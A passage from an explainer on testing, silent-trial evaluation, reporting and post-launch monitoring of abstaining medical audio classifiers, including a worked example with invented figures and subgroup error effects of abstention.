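Li and colleagues conclude that the shortage of labelled deaths was the main limit on performance, but the hospital would need a better classifier as well as more patients. When they used 61 calibration patients, only 1% of the groups fell short, but the system still reviewed 85% of patients. The model's AUROC was only 0.69. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width among patients who died and those who survived, then even with unlimited labels it could release only about a quarter of all patients while sending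 90% of those who died to review.

### Testing at a new site

The team should first run the system at another site with the model and thresholds unchanged. When Saky and colleagues applied their network to another collection of lung sounds, it recognized none of the healthy cases. Its overall accuracy still looked high because most of the recordings came from sick people, but the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy cases was 50%, no better than guessing.

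If the unchanged system fails, the team can recalibrate it on local patients, but must then test the new thresholds on different patients. A good result at one hospital doesn't guarantee a good result at another, as a researcher warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### Running silently beside normal care

In a silent trial, the frozen system processes live recordings, but clinicians don't see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that this stage has received less attention than developing algorithms or running formal clinical studies.

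Silent trials can reveal problems that don't show up in stored data, such as recordings that arrive late or without a patient's age. According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), they can measure delays, missing data and coverage, but a separate comparison is needed to find out whether the system helps patients or causes unnecessary review. *Artificial intelligence in context* recommends silent trials for choosing thresholds and checking fairness locally. If a hospital changes a threshold during the trial, it should test the new one on patients who arrive later.

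*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers models that predict when hospital patients will get worse. Their silent evaluations lasted between two weeks and ten months, averaging 4.4 months. The number of sick patients in an evaluation is a better guide to whether it is sufficient than how long it has run. To show with 95% confidence that the system releases fewer than 10% of sick patients, a hospital needs 29 sick patients with none released, or 46 with one released. If 5% of patients are sick, the hospital would need about 580 or 920 patients in total.

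The hospital also has to find out which patients were sick. *The silent trial*, a study of a kidney condition in which urine flow is blocked, counted patients as having the condition if they had surgery, but acknowledges that surgery depends partly on patients' preferences and surgeons' judgment. A heart-sound trial would have a similar problem if only patients with an audible murmur got an ultrasound scan, because it would miss sick patients whose murmurs nobody heard. Scanning a random sample of the patients that the system would have released would solve this.

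Reviewers can take part without affecting care by listening to the deferred recordings afterwards. This measures how long they take and how accurate they are. The protocol should specify what happens if they hear something urgent that the patient's own doctor missed. Reviewing recordings afterwards doesn't test how doctors behave when they see the system abstain, which matters because Jabbour and colleagues found that a deferral message can lead to missed treatments.

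The next step is a comparison in live use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes such a comparison for a language-model tool at Penda, a healthcare provider. Some clinicians saw the tool's alerts. For the others, it ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could compare similar visits in both groups. A trial of an audio classifier could similarly log the recordings that the classifier would have deferred for human review. At Penda, early live use also revealed that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's feedback, which testing before deployment had missed.

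### What to report

Suppose a silent trial includes 1,000 patients, 50 of them with heart disease. The system releases 700 patients (8 sick), flags 60 (25 sick) and defers 240 (17 sick). A reviewer listens to all 300 flagged and deferred recordings at three minutes each, and finds the disease in 22 of the flagged patients and 11 of the deferred ones. The results are invented, but a real report should contain all of these measures:

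| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 760 of 1,000 | 76% |
| Selective risk | (8 + 35) of 760 | 5.7% |
| Share of sick patients released | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Disease among released patients | 8 of 700 | 1.1% |
| Review time | 300 × 3 minutes | 15 hours |
| Reviewer's sensitivity on deferred cases | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| Reviewer's specificity on deferred cases | 178 of 223 | 80% |
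| Sick patients missed by the whole workflow | (8 + 3 + 6) of 50 | 34% |

The workflow misses a third of the sick patients despite coverage of 76% and a selective risk of 5.7%, and the reviewer makes more than half of those errors. If the software can't analyze some recordings, the report should also give their number and include those patients in the final row.

The hospital should also break down the results by age group, sex, device and any other group it has reason to worry about. Sahoo and colleagues show that abstention can raise the error rate for one group while lowering it overall. They tested image classifiers on photographs of birds against land or water, with an abstention rule based on the margin. In one test, lowering the target coverage from 90% to 70% reduced the overall error rate from 27.9% to 24.6%, but raised it in the worst group from 57.2% to 60.8%.

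Abstention can raise a group's error rate when a classifier is more confident in its wrong answers for that group than in its right ones. Suppose a murmur classifier mislabels 40 of 100 recordings from older patients, and the rule abstains on 30 recordings, 25 of which the classifier had labeled correctly. The remaining 70 include 35 errors, so the error rate rises from 40% to 50%. But with a more accurate version of the bird classifier, abstention lowered the worst group's error rate from 30.6% to 24.0%.

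A different score won't necessarily fix the imbalance. Using the largest logit instead of the margin made coverage more even on the bird photographs but led to more errors overall. In a second collection, it raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. The groups in these experiments were image backgrounds, so the results provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in patients.

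Test results should include both coverage and selective risk for each group, since a group can have few errors only because the system abstained on nearly all of its recordings. They should also include confidence intervals for small groups. Sahoo and colleagues don't report a group's error rate if the classifier accepted fewer than 25 of its images. Even with 25 images, two errors give an error rate of 8% with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 25%.

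### Monitoring after launch

The tests cover the patients and devices of one period, so the hospital has to keep checking the workflow after deployment. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, reviewed the monitoring methods that researchers have proposed or used and the arguments for and against them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that studies use inconsistent terms and very different designs. The rules below rest on statistical reasoning, not on trials in clinical audio.

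The deferral rate is the easiest warning sign to monitor because it requires no true labels. Suppose the system normally defers 10% of the 200 recordings it receives each week. The hospital would expect about 20 deferrals a week, with a standard deviation of about 4, and could investigate any week with 33 or more, which chance alone would rarely produce. If the rate doubled to 20%, this alarm would have about a 90% chance of going off in the first week. A rise to 13% would typically go undetected for a couple of months, so the hospital should also track a running total of deferrals.

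The hospital should calculate the deferral rate separately for each device. If a new stethoscope supplied 20 of the week's 200 recordings and the system deferred 46% of those, as the distance score did in Park and colleagues' test, the weekly total would be about 27 deferrals, too low to trigger the alarm. The problem would be obvious in the new stethoscope's own count, which would be nine deferrals instead of the expected two.

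A sudden fall in deferrals deserves the same attention as a rise. In the lung-cancer audit, less review meant that the system was releasing patients who later died. The deferral rate may also stay constant while accuracy collapses, if the classifier assigns high confidence to recordings it misclassifies.

To catch such failures, the hospital needs to check a random sample of the recordings that the system accepted. For a cough counter, staff can listen to the recordings, but for a disease classifier, they need to give the patients a scan or laboratory test. If the hospital checks 50 released patients a month and 5% of released patients are sick, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one sick patient in the first month. Small changes take much longer to detect. To show that fewer than 1% of released patients are sick, the hospital needs 299 checks without a case, which takes about six months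 at the same rate.

The hospital should decide in advance how it will respond to each finding:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Deferrals rise on one device | Stop automatic labels on that device and test it like a new site |
| The disease becomes more or less common | Refit the probabilities and thresholds, then check the released patients again |
| Random checks find too many missed cases | Stop releasing patients until someone finds the cause |
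| The developer retrains the network | Rebuild the distance reference, set new thresholds and repeat the tests |

A retrained network may also need a regulator's approval, depending on the change plan.

After launch, most new labels come from deferred and flagged patients, because those are the patients people examine. Thresholds recalibrated on these patients alone would suit difficult recordings but could be badly wrong for the rest. The hospital should therefore recalibrate on a random sample of all patients. At 5% prevalence, sampling 50 patients a month would take about four months on average to yield nine sick patients, the minimum for a class-specific threshold at 10% allowed error. Testing that threshold would require additional patients.
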